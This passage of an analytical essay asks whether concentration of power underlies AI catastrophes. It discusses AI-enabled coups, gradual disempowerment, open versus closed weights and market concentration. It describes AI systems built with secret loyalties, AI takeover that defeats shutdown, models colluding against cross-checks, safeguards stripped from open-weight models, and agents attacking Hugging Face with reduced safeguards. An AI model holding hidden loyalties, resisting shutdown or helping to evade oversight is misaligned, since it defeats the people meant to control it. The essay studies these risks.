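There are several reasons to expect a gap. The cost of developing the most advanced models has been multiplying by about two and a half each year, which limits how many companies can compete. Governments might merge projects to protect the technology from spies. And once AI automates AI research, a short lead could become a very large one. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page.

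*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about economies, arguing that a small lead grows proportionally larger if growth keeps speeding up. Suppose one country follows another's path three months behind, and the leader's economy doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three. When the leader completes its first doubling, the follower's economy is about 84 per cent as large. When the leader completes its third, the follower's is only half as large, though still three months behind. If every doubling took the same amount of time, the ratio would stay constant.

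Some evidence points against a fall in the number of competitors. Forethought counts four groups that trained models near the top of the cost range between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, so less wealthy developers can often copy an advance within a year or two. Rivals may also steal models, and rising profits may attract new companies. Forethought thinks these reasons are weaker than the reasons to expect concentration. That judgement depends heavily on how fast AI progresses, because a developer a year behind can still be a serious opponent if progress is slow.

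A gap could also open inside a company. Many employees can use new models before the public can, which makes it harder for one executive to use them secretly. Secret use would become easier if the company restricted its most dangerous models and AI replaced the researchers who now need access. An executive could claim an exemption from the restrictions by saying he needed the models for his work, and a head of state could claim one by citing national security.

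These risk factors can also reinforce one another. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the United States puts all advanced AI development under a single director. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer to him and has them build secret loyalties into everything they design. No outside body has AI good enough to find these loyalties. The army adopts the systems, and when the president escalates a conflict abroad, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

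### Coups with military AI

Forethought describes four ways someone could gain enough force for a coup. Military AI systems might openly obey one person, or they might be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. A group with superior hacking skills might seize some of an army's autonomous weapons and disable others, especially if one company's AI had designed most of them and they shared flaws. Finally, someone might secretly build a new force, using AI to design it and robots to manufacture it, so that few people could report it.

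One objection to all four is that physical force is slow to automate. Robots need factories and materials, and armies take years to test and buy equipment. Forethought expects military competition to shorten these delays. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1. But it also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task, so lower costs alone would not make them effective soldiers.

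Forethought's other answer is that a coup would not require a fully automated army, because small forces have carried out coups before. Sixty soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These groups were too small to defeat the rest of the army, which did not fight them.

Davidson explains this with a theory from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side and to end up with the winner, so each one does what he expects the others to do. A coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that it has already won. Even a minority can bring this about, because soldiers who dislike the new rulers have no safe way to find out that most of their colleagues do too.

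On this theory, 60 robots could do what 60 soldiers did in Dahomey only if everyone else stood aside. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to defend the constitution, so a small robot force might face resistance from nearly the whole army. Davidson told AXRP that this would change if most of the force were automated. If 10 per cent of its systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough. Programming robots to stay out of politics as a precaution could therefore remove the opposition that a coup would otherwise meet.

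### Coups from within the government or a company

A head of state can also take over gradually by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters and removing the limits on his power one by one. Political scientists call this backsliding. In extreme cases it ends in an executive coup, in which a leader who gained office by legal means overturns the legal order. Venezuela was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

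Backsliding is usually a struggle that the leader's opponents can still win. Davidson thinks AI could help the leader in two ways. If he had sole access to advanced AI, he could get better political advice and more persuasive propaganda than his opponents. He could also replace officials with AI systems, and would then no longer need to justify each step to a coalition of supporters with principles of their own. A government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would also need its citizens less.

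This route needs no robot army at the start, so slow military automation would not prevent it. It depends on whether AI becomes good at politics. Davidson said in the AXRP interview that AI models had done better in studies of persuasion than he had expected. He expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately. A model can't learn as quickly from a political plan, because the results may take years to appear and may have many causes.

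Davidson considers a coup by a company more speculative. The nearest precedents are the "banana republics", where American companies operated in much poorer countries and a fruit company arranged a military coup that served its interests. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its weapons to take over a state. This is partly because weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains, and partly because armies buy from several companies, which would have to conspire. Both obstacles would shrink if weapons became autonomous and one company's AI designed most of them.

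A government could try to break up a company long before it became that powerful. Forethought replies that competition lawsuits can take many years, that a monopoly is legal in the United States if the company does nothing anti-competitive, and that lobbyists often find it easier to block a law than to pass one. These are good reasons to doubt that the courts would act in time, but weaker reasons to doubt that a government could act at all, since it would still control the police and the army during the years the company was building its factories.

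### Evidence about likelihood

Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become less common in recent decades, and they mostly happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy. Judging by this record alone, established democracies might be fairly safe.

One exception is Chile, where the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the coup ended 46 years of democratic rule, six months after Allende's coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote in congressional elections. A long democratic record therefore doesn't guarantee that a democracy will survive, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often established democracies fall.

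Forethought's stronger reply is that if these democracies resist military coups because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution, their record will be a poor guide to what happens once machines replace the soldiers. The record remains relevant as long as people do most of the fighting. It is also less reassuring about backsliding, which has affected relatively mature democracies such as Hungary and Poland as well as Venezuela.

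Davidson also argues that very few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of them already run governments and AI companies. He told AXRP that, partly for this reason, he thought AI-enabled coups were probably the second most important AI risk, after AI takeover and ahead of terrorists making biological weapons, though he had not studied the comparison in depth. The motive may be common, but many leaders who wanted more power never attempted a coup, often because they expected to fail. The likelihood of AI-enabled coups therefore depends mainly on how much AI would improve the chances of success.

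In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos led to discussion of whether one of the routes to seizing power had become more feasible. Mythos could find and exploit software weaknesses without human help, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly. The company gave access to a small set of customers, and later to partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers had similar tools.

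The argument for concern is that such a model reduces the number of skilled people needed to disrupt a country's infrastructure at a critical moment, such as a disputed election. Seizing control of a state would take much more. The route to power through hacking that Forethought describes also requires an army that relies on autonomous weapons, which Mythos did nothing to bring about. Mythos is more directly relevant to the risk from exclusive access. Anthropic made an attack harder by sharing Mythos with defenders first, but this also meant that a private company decided who could protect themselves. The advantage of early access may be brief if other developers soon build equally capable models.

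*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the likelihood of harm, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the others' ratings and anonymous reasons and could revise their own, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy around the world.

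On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18.0 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no further precautions against AI risks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. With pragmatic and cost-effective precautions, they put the chance at 11 per cent. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the 24 risks, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. The only risk chosen more often was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent.

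These figures do not estimate the chance of a coup, because the category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert might have been thinking of monopolies that cost the public $100 billion but did not topple any government. The researchers also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Power centralisation was among the risks on which the experts disagreed most, since there is no historical rate to start from. The fall from 18 to 11 per cent does not show that any particular safeguard would work, because the researchers left each expert to imagine the precautions.

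## The argument that AI catastrophes have separate causes

AI catastrophes may have no more in common than drownings and car crashes, which are both fatal accidents but require different safeguards. A coup requires plotters and an AI takeover requires AI systems that defy people, but a laboratory accident can happen without either.

Sienicki and Sienicki identify four starting points for AI catastrophes, close to those of Hendrycks and colleagues: misaligned AI, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They argue that these can overlap but need not share causes or call for the same safeguards.

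A misaligned system that acts on its own is more dangerous if it is capable, can act without approval, has access to tools and accounts, keeps working for a long time and adapts to opposition. Misuse may require hardly any of these traits. A chatbot with no tools or memory could help a poisoner while doing exactly what its user asked. Taking away an agent's permissions would therefore protect against a misaligned system but do little to stop the poisoner.

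An organisation may fail because it divides responsibility, so that each team assumes another has tested the system. Better procedures could prevent that, but they would do less to stop a company from knowingly releasing an unsafe system because a rival is about to release one.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat concentration of power as one of seven channels through which AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Others include infrastructure failure and military escalation. They say that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who claims it would lead to one has to explain how the powerful actor's influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correcting it fail.

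This is a good objection to treating every monopoly as a step towards disaster, but it doesn't yet refute the common-mechanism view. Disasters that start differently can still depend on the same thing later, just as a forest fire needs dry wood whether a cigarette or lightning started it. The view therefore has to be tested against the whole course of a catastrophe.

### From an initiating failure to a failed recovery

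Sienicki and Sienicki set out that course as a chain:

1. AI contributes to a hazardous process, through any of the four causes.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People try to intervene and fail.
5. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows.
6. People fail to preserve or rebuild what they need.
7. Humanity goes extinct, civilisation collapses irreversibly, or people permanently lose their influence.

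Suppose most electricity companies in a region use the same AI system to balance supply and demand, and it misjudges a heatwave. The power fails, then the water pumps and telephone networks fail too. Engineers can't coordinate a restart without telephones. Many people might die, but the failures would probably end there, because help would arrive from elsewhere. Anyone who called the blackout an existential risk would have to explain why it would spread around the world and why the survivors could never rebuild.

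Each step needs its own evidence, although some steps may happen together and a catastrophe may start partway through the chain. Blocking any step that a catastrophe depends on would stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim to show that any catastrophe would complete the chain.

The common-mechanism view holds that people fail to intervene because some actor has become too powerful to stop. The blackout shows that they can also fail because their equipment is broken. In other cases, they might notice the problem too late or disagree about what to do. The view is more convincing as an explanation of why people never recover. Survivors could replace broken equipment, so it is hard to see why they would fail forever unless something kept defeating them, and a powerful opponent is one of the few things that could. But extinction would rule out recovery even if there were no opponent, and survivors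 might also have lost knowledge or resources that they couldn't regain.

Separate causes can also combine. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a financial crash that costs $1 trillion and a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that costs the same. The expected total loss is $200 billion whether or not the two are related:

expected total loss = (0.1 × $1 trillion) + (0.1 × $1 trillion) = $200 billion

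If two disasters each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of both is 1 per cent if they are unrelated, but 10 per cent if the same event always triggers both. Two simultaneous disasters may overwhelm a society that could have coped with either. Sienicki and Sienicki add that if one disaster makes the other more damaging, separate estimates of their losses cannot simply be summed. Researchers may therefore need to study different causes together, even if no single actor is behind them.

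### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power permanently without a disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improved slowly and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The argument starts from two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people, however imperfectly. One is that people deliberately steer them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that they all depend on human work and thought, so they do badly if they neglect people too much. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Even very cruel regimes have needed people, so those people kept some influence, and a regime that failed to meet their basic needs would eventually collapse.

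The process would probably be easiest to see in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the buyers have money mainly because they work too. If AI did this work more cheaply, wages would fall, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

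Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this replacement. A company that insisted on close human oversight would make decisions more slowly than its rivals and might go out of business. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but face few equivalent requirements when they use AI. The mere expectation of automation might speed it up. If students and employers think AI will soon do a job, they have less reason to invest in training for it, which makes AI more necessary.

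A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needed. In culture, AI could replace people as artists and companions, and states could use it to influence what people believe.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed these losses and tried to stop them, each loss would make the others harder to resist. Citizens could ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI would spend some of their growing wealth on changing policy and public opinion. If the companies succeeded, they would replace more workers and have still more to spend. Meanwhile, citizens would have less money, and strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work.

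In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people could live well on investments or a basic income while AI systems made more and more of the economy's decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems could use land and energy more profitably and would bid up their price. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually lead to extinction.

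The most obvious objection is that earlier technologies also replaced workers, who then found other work. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through the spread of electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, while AI may be able to do the complex tasks as well. We can't settle this from history, since no earlier machine could do most human thinking, but a large and lasting fall in labour's share would be one early sign that the theory is right.

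Another possible answer is for a government to tax AI companies heavily and give the money to its citizens, who would then keep their power as consumers. This might work for as long as voters controlled the government. But people would rely on a state that no longer needed them, so it would be safest to secure their political rights before they lost their economic leverage.

### Economic and epistemic routes to concentrated power

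Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes similar changes in her 80,000 Hours problem profile on extreme power concentration. She discusses deliberate seizures of power as well as an economic route to concentration and an epistemic one, which works through what people can know.

In the economic route, AI replaces human labour and the profits go to a small number of people. Governments then stop depending on their citizens' work and taxes, and citizens lose their means of putting pressure on governments. In the epistemic route, people can no longer see what is happening, so they are unlikely to organise against a shift in power. They might get most of their information from AI systems that a few companies control, or events might move too fast for them to follow.

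Neither route is certain to end badly. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, so a government with another source of income may still answer to its citizens. However, Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and their democracy was well established before the discovery. AI might also help people understand events by checking claims or explaining a complicated law.

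Hadshar's routes to concentrated power and gradual disempowerment share many steps, but differ in who ends up with the power. Hadshar is concerned that a few people will gain power at everyone else's expense. Kulveit and colleagues say that debate has often focused on that outcome, and raise the possibility that power could instead pass to AI systems, leaving people in general with less.

### Whether power that nobody directs is concentrated

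Gradual disempowerment might not concentrate power at all, because people could lose power without anyone in particular gaining it. If millions of AI systems competed on behalf of thousands of companies, perhaps none of them could gain much power, and the economy might move in a direction that no person or AI system had chosen.

One reply is that somebody will still own the companies, the data centres and the land. If a few owners receive most of the income from AI, they could spend it on politics and could tell their companies to change course. On this view, gradual disempowerment looks undirected only because the owners are content with where it is going.

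Whether this reply works depends on how much control owners have. Suppose a bank's owner insists that a person approve every loan. If rival banks let AI approve loans in seconds, her bank may lose its customers, and she would then have no influence over how loans are made, even though she owns a bank. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could closely supervise AI labour on such a scale, because it would be too fast and complex. They suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

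The number of owners also matters. If three owners controlled nearly all AI, they could agree to keep human oversight without any of them losing business to the others. Together they would hold disproportionate power, even if they never used it. Thousands of owners in rival countries would find such an agreement much harder to reach and enforce. Gradual disempowerment could therefore be a case of concentrated power or not, depending on who owns AI and whether they can still control it.

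### Six cases

The table records, for each of six cases, whether an actor had already gained power that others could no longer check, and whether checking that power would have prevented the harm. It uses these two criteria because calling anyone who causes harm powerful would be circular.

| Case | Who holds disproportionate power? | Does it come before the harm? | Would checking it prevent the harm? |
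|---|---|---|---|
| A lone actor releases an engineered pandemic | Nobody | No | No, as there is none to check |
| A cyberattack on infrastructure | Usually nobody | No, though attackers may briefly control vital systems | Usually not |
| Sudden loss of control | AI systems | Yes, before the worst of it | Yes, if people act early enough |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems as a group, a few owners, or nobody | It grows along with the harm | Perhaps, if a few owners hold it |
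| An organisational accident | Nobody | No | No, as there is none to check |
| A war driven by an AI race | Nobody yet | No, but the fear of it does | Partly, if neither side could gain a decisive lead |

The pandemic is the clearest counterexample, since the police could arrest the person making the pathogen at any time before its release. The risk from AI here depends on how much it adds to what such a person could already do, which researchers call uplift. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that measuring uplift requires comparing people who use AI with similar people who use ordinary sources, and that someone who answers questions better with AI may still fail in a laboratory. The relevant safeguards include screening, laboratory controls, public health measures and restrictions on who can use the model.

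A cyberattack is a less clear case because the attacker may be a state. But a state that can disable its neighbour's power stations is usually still open to retaliation, so its power can be checked. Concentration may matter more on the victim's side. If every power station uses the same software, one flaw exposes them all. The software's supplier has a large market share and may be at fault, but it didn't want the attack and might not have been able to resist a regulator. Using varied software and keeping manual backups would limit the damage whoever the attacker was.

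Sudden loss of control fits the common mechanism best. In a takeover, AI systems first gain access, money or weapons, and then use them to defeat attempts to shut them down. Limiting these gains in time would prevent the takeover. Gradual loss of control fits less well, because people's loss of influence is both the process and the harm. There may be no point when someone has gained the power but not yet done the damage.

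An organisational accident might happen when one team at a chemical company connects an AI agent to the plant's controls without telling the safety team, and the agent opens the wrong valves, even though everyone involved has a manager who could have stopped them. Power could still contribute to such accidents, for instance if the company were strong enough to ignore inspectors, and better inspection could address that cause. But accidents also happen at companies without such influence.

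A country might start a war because it fears that its rival's AI will soon make resistance impossible, even if the two are almost equal at the time. Concern about disproportionate power is relevant here even though nobody has it yet, because a guarantee that neither country could gain a decisive lead would remove this motive. Such a guarantee would not remove every danger. Sienicki and Sienicki cite work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on how AI could shorten the time for military decisions and lead to misperception. A government with only minutes to decide might mistake an error for an attack, whatever the balance of power.

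The common mechanism therefore clearly fits one of the six cases and may fit another. This count does not measure how much of the risk the mechanism accounts for, because one likely catastrophe could matter more than five unlikely ones. The count would also be higher if the list included AI-enabled coups.

Concentration of power is more plausible as the common cause of permanent catastrophes than of all AI catastrophes, because an entrenched ruler or AI system could prevent recovery indefinitely. But this narrower claim still doesn't cover a pandemic that left no survivors, or gradual disempowerment in which nobody is in charge. It also leaves out disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, which are worth preventing even if humanity recovers.

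### How people disagree about AI risk

If catastrophes have separate causes, people who argue about "AI risk" may have different dangers in mind. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examines the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives.

They collected 463 transcripts, covering episodes up to April 2025, and used three language models to analyse what the guests said. Two models worked separately, and the third compared their results and settled the differences. The models identified each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed. They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and moral judgements.

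The models found 82 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, of which 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, of which 1,072 contained a real disagreement. For each of these 1,072 pairs, the models looked for the root of the dispute, meaning the earliest conflict that did not depend on another.

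Truong and colleagues found that the two sides rarely disagreed about moral values. People on both sides thought human extinction would be terrible. They disagreed mainly about causes, especially about whether designers can control how a complex system behaves or whether it will develop properties that nobody anticipated. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that engineers can control AI's behaviour through design, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling superintelligence is impossible.

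Truong and colleagues sorted 518 causal roots of disagreement into 12 themes, one of which was whether the danger comes from human misuse or from AI itself. The three most common themes together made up nearly 48 per cent, so most of the causal disputes were about something else.

The study paired optimists with pessimists, never two pessimists with different fears, so it can't show how far people who fear misuse disagree with people who fear autonomous AI. The 1,072 disagreements are also not independent. Each optimistic conclusion appeared in up to 43 of them, so a single guest's argument could affect the totals considerably. All three models agreed on the root in only about 69 per cent of the disagreements. In a larger version of the analysis, which allowed a disagreement to have several roots, LeCun and Yampolskiy's had three. One was whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, which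 concerns the balance of power between systems as much as their design.

One guest, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine, said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from AI being too capable. In the larger analysis, the models classified this conclusion as both optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety and reliability of AI systems.

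## Whether AI is safer in few hands or in many

A measure that prevents one AI catastrophe can make another more likely. Suppose a company builds a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. If the company lets only a few institutions use it, a lone terrorist can't, but those institutions gain the kind of exclusive access that could help someone stage a coup. Publishing the model would prevent that exclusive access but let the terrorist download it.

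Much of the argument is about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model over the internet. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) explains that this developer can restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it and for what. Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, anyone can copy or alter them, and nobody can recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open models as a concern for every country, because released weights cross borders.

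### The case for few hands

The simplest reason to restrict access to AI is that fewer people could then misuse it. Small risks add up across people. If each person with access independently has a one in 100,000 chance of using a model to cause a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.01 per cent with ten people and more than 99.99 per cent with a million.

The calculation assumes that people with access can't stop one another. This is reasonable for a pathogen, since having the same model would not help the other 999,999 people undo the release of a virus, but less so for a coup, which opponents with equally good AI might defeat. Restricting access therefore makes most sense for capabilities that help attackers much more than defenders.

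Fewer developers could also ease the race to build AI. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to neglect safety, and that the risk of war between great powers would disappear if one country held all the power. Security would be simpler too, with fewer copies of the model weights to guard.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international coordination and better alignment techniques could reduce the same risks without putting anyone in sole control. It also warns that the process of concentrating power could itself be dangerous. A government that expects the winner to take everything has more reason to gamble on an unsafe system or sabotage a rival.

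The most extreme version of the case for few hands is a case for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can permanently prevent threats to its supremacy. A singleton could end arms races and stop dangerous technologies from spreading. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested a limited version, an "AI nanny" slightly more intelligent than people, which would watch over the world and delay more powerful AI until people knew how to make it safe.

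Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a world democracy, or a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement, as well as a dictatorship. But a bad singleton would be much harder to remove than a bad government is today, because it would have no foreign rivals and could suppress any internal opposition. People would therefore have to get a singleton right the first time. Bostrom regards a stable, repressive world regime as an existential risk, and the economist Bryan Caplan has suggested that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

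### Terrorism and open-weight models

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center examined the danger of leaving AI in many hands in a "pre-mortem", which involves imagining a disaster to work out how it might happen. Their October 2026 study covers AI-enabled terrorist incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote it, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds. These are far below the scale of a catastrophe that could end civilisation, so the study is informative about serious misuse but not very informative about extinction.

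Casper expects such an incident to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The developer of a closed model can remove hazardous research from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and block suspicious users. He thinks these protections work very well together, though not perfectly. An open-weight model is harder to protect because anyone can retrain it to stop refusing, which he says costs a few thousand dollars at most.

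Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that Hadley directs, gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, open and closed models scored similarly, but every model stripped of its safeguards failed. One of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 in a stripped version. The tools for stripping a model are free and take only minutes on small models. The test measured only whether a model supplied what the user asked for, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have carried out an attack with the answers.

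Keeping a model's weights private does not by itself prevent misuse. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that in a test by the US Government Accountability Office, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. It also cites interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, who described using leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal and learn from failed attacks.

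This doesn't necessarily contradict Casper's confidence in closed models, because he was talking about the best available safeguards. He also said that companies concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber risks, so their protection against conventional attacks may be weaker. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards differ greatly between companies, so a terrorist refused by one model could look for another that will help. Restricting AI to a handful of companies would therefore reduce misuse much more if all of them had good safeguards.

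None of these cases was a mass-casualty attack that AI made possible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Boko Haram interviews fit this view because they describe an experienced group getting better at what it already did. They don't show that AI would let an amateur kill thousands of people, and the case for keeping AI in few hands rests mostly on that possibility.

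### Plural AI

The computer scientist and science fiction author Ramez Naam believes concentration of power is the greatest risk from AI. In a November 2026 interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues for giving as many people as possible access to many different models. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing how its government lied to people.

Naam compares AI to the printing press. He quotes Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and that the authorities needed full control over the presses. Martin Luther later used printing to spread his criticisms of the Church, which lost much of its power over what people could read. Naam concludes that people in power tend to call a technology dangerous when it mainly threatens them.

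In an earlier essay, Naam contrasts a plural world with a singleton, which he describes as one extremely powerful AI built by whoever succeeds first. He argues that overconcentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict AI. His idea of a singleton is narrower than Bostrom's, so the history he cites is a better argument against giving one developer control of the world than against enforceable global rules.

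The historical examples also tend to be technologies whose harms people could correct as they went along. A printer who published a dangerous book did not risk killing everyone, and society had centuries to adapt to printing. A reader commenting on the essay objected that diversity is not always good, giving nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as an example. Some AI capabilities are probably more like books and others more like weapons, and a single model may have both kinds.

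Naam's other arguments are more practical. He thinks competition between several closed models is much safer than a monopoly, and that open models make a monopoly even less likely. Customers can switch between language models easily, whereas changing a computer's operating system may mean replacing all the programs that run on it. He also thinks defenders need broad access to AI to protect their own systems.

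The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, carried out by OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards, offers some support for this. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards on those models blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers.

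But the incident does not show that developers should publish their most powerful models, because GLM 5.2 was already available and proved good enough. A developer could also have avoided the refusals by giving verified defenders a less restricted version of its closed model, although Hugging Face would then have had to send sensitive records outside the company. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted model ready to run in-house for work that the commercial models refuse.

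Naam accepts that wider access may cause harm at first. He expects software defenders to win in the long run, but thinks attacks will get worse in the near term because attackers adapt faster. He points out that many current attackers use closed models whose safeguards they have bypassed. His optimism about defence does not carry over easily from software, where one repair can protect every user who installs it, to biology, where people have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

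He would also like developers to use one another's AIs to check their own. This could make a secret loyalty harder to hide, because a rival's model would be less likely to share it. The Hugging Face attack provides little evidence about whether models from different companies would collude, because most of the agents ran on the same model. The checks would be weaker if the models were less independent than they looked. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) notes that some laboratories train their models on the output of leading ones, which could pass on the same blind spots.

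Naam says he would change his mind if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". It is hard to say what evidence would establish this before it was too late. Read literally, his condition also excludes a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen, since the model would not be acting by itself. People who favour tighter control often worry about this kind of attack.

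### How concentrated AI is now

Naam's argument depends partly on whether competition will last. Some layers of the AI industry already have few suppliers, while others have more. *AI Chip Owners*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates who owns AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates who uses them. Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031* gives figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group on cloud services.

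| Layer | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI chips, by value | Nvidia, 83% | First quarter of 2026 | Stead and Hobbs |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | 2026 | Stead and Hobbs |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Spending on all cloud services | Amazon, 29%; Microsoft, 20%; Google, 13% | Third quarter of 2025 | Computer Weekly |
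| Use of AI computing power | Five leading developers, probably under half | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

The figures for Nvidia and TSMC are second-hand, and Nvidia's share depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's holding comes from chips it designed. Those chips therefore provide nearly a fifth of the total, which leaves at most about 81 per cent for Nvidia, and less once chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei are counted.

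Epoch AI's estimates also suggest that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own less than the two-thirds of AI computing capacity that Stead and Hobbs say they control. If five companies own 71 per cent and Meta owns about 10 per cent, then Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together own about 61 per cent. "Control" might include chips that the companies rent from others, which could explain some of the difference. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive 62 per cent of spending on cloud services, but that spending covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

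OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the cloud companies could in principle cut them off. This is a useful check on the developers, but the five largest owners of AI chips are all American, so the US government has legal authority over all of them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips.

Developers may also come to use much more of the total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share after t years would be:

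share = 20% × (4/3)^t

It would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, and it is not a reliable forecast, because the two companies would increasingly depend on how fast the whole industry could make chips and because investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Models are the most competitive layer. Epoch AI has found that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months, and Casper puts the gap at about six. Epoch AI also found that the lead in capabilities changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly so far. But this count can include only models whose abilities are known outside the company, so a developer might be further ahead with a model it keeps to itself.

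The short lag also limits how much closed developers can achieve by withholding a model. Casper expected an open-weight model to match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol around Christmas 2026. If so, restricting the closed models would give defenders only some months to repair their software, though that may help a great deal if they use the time well.

### How large and how long a lead would have to be

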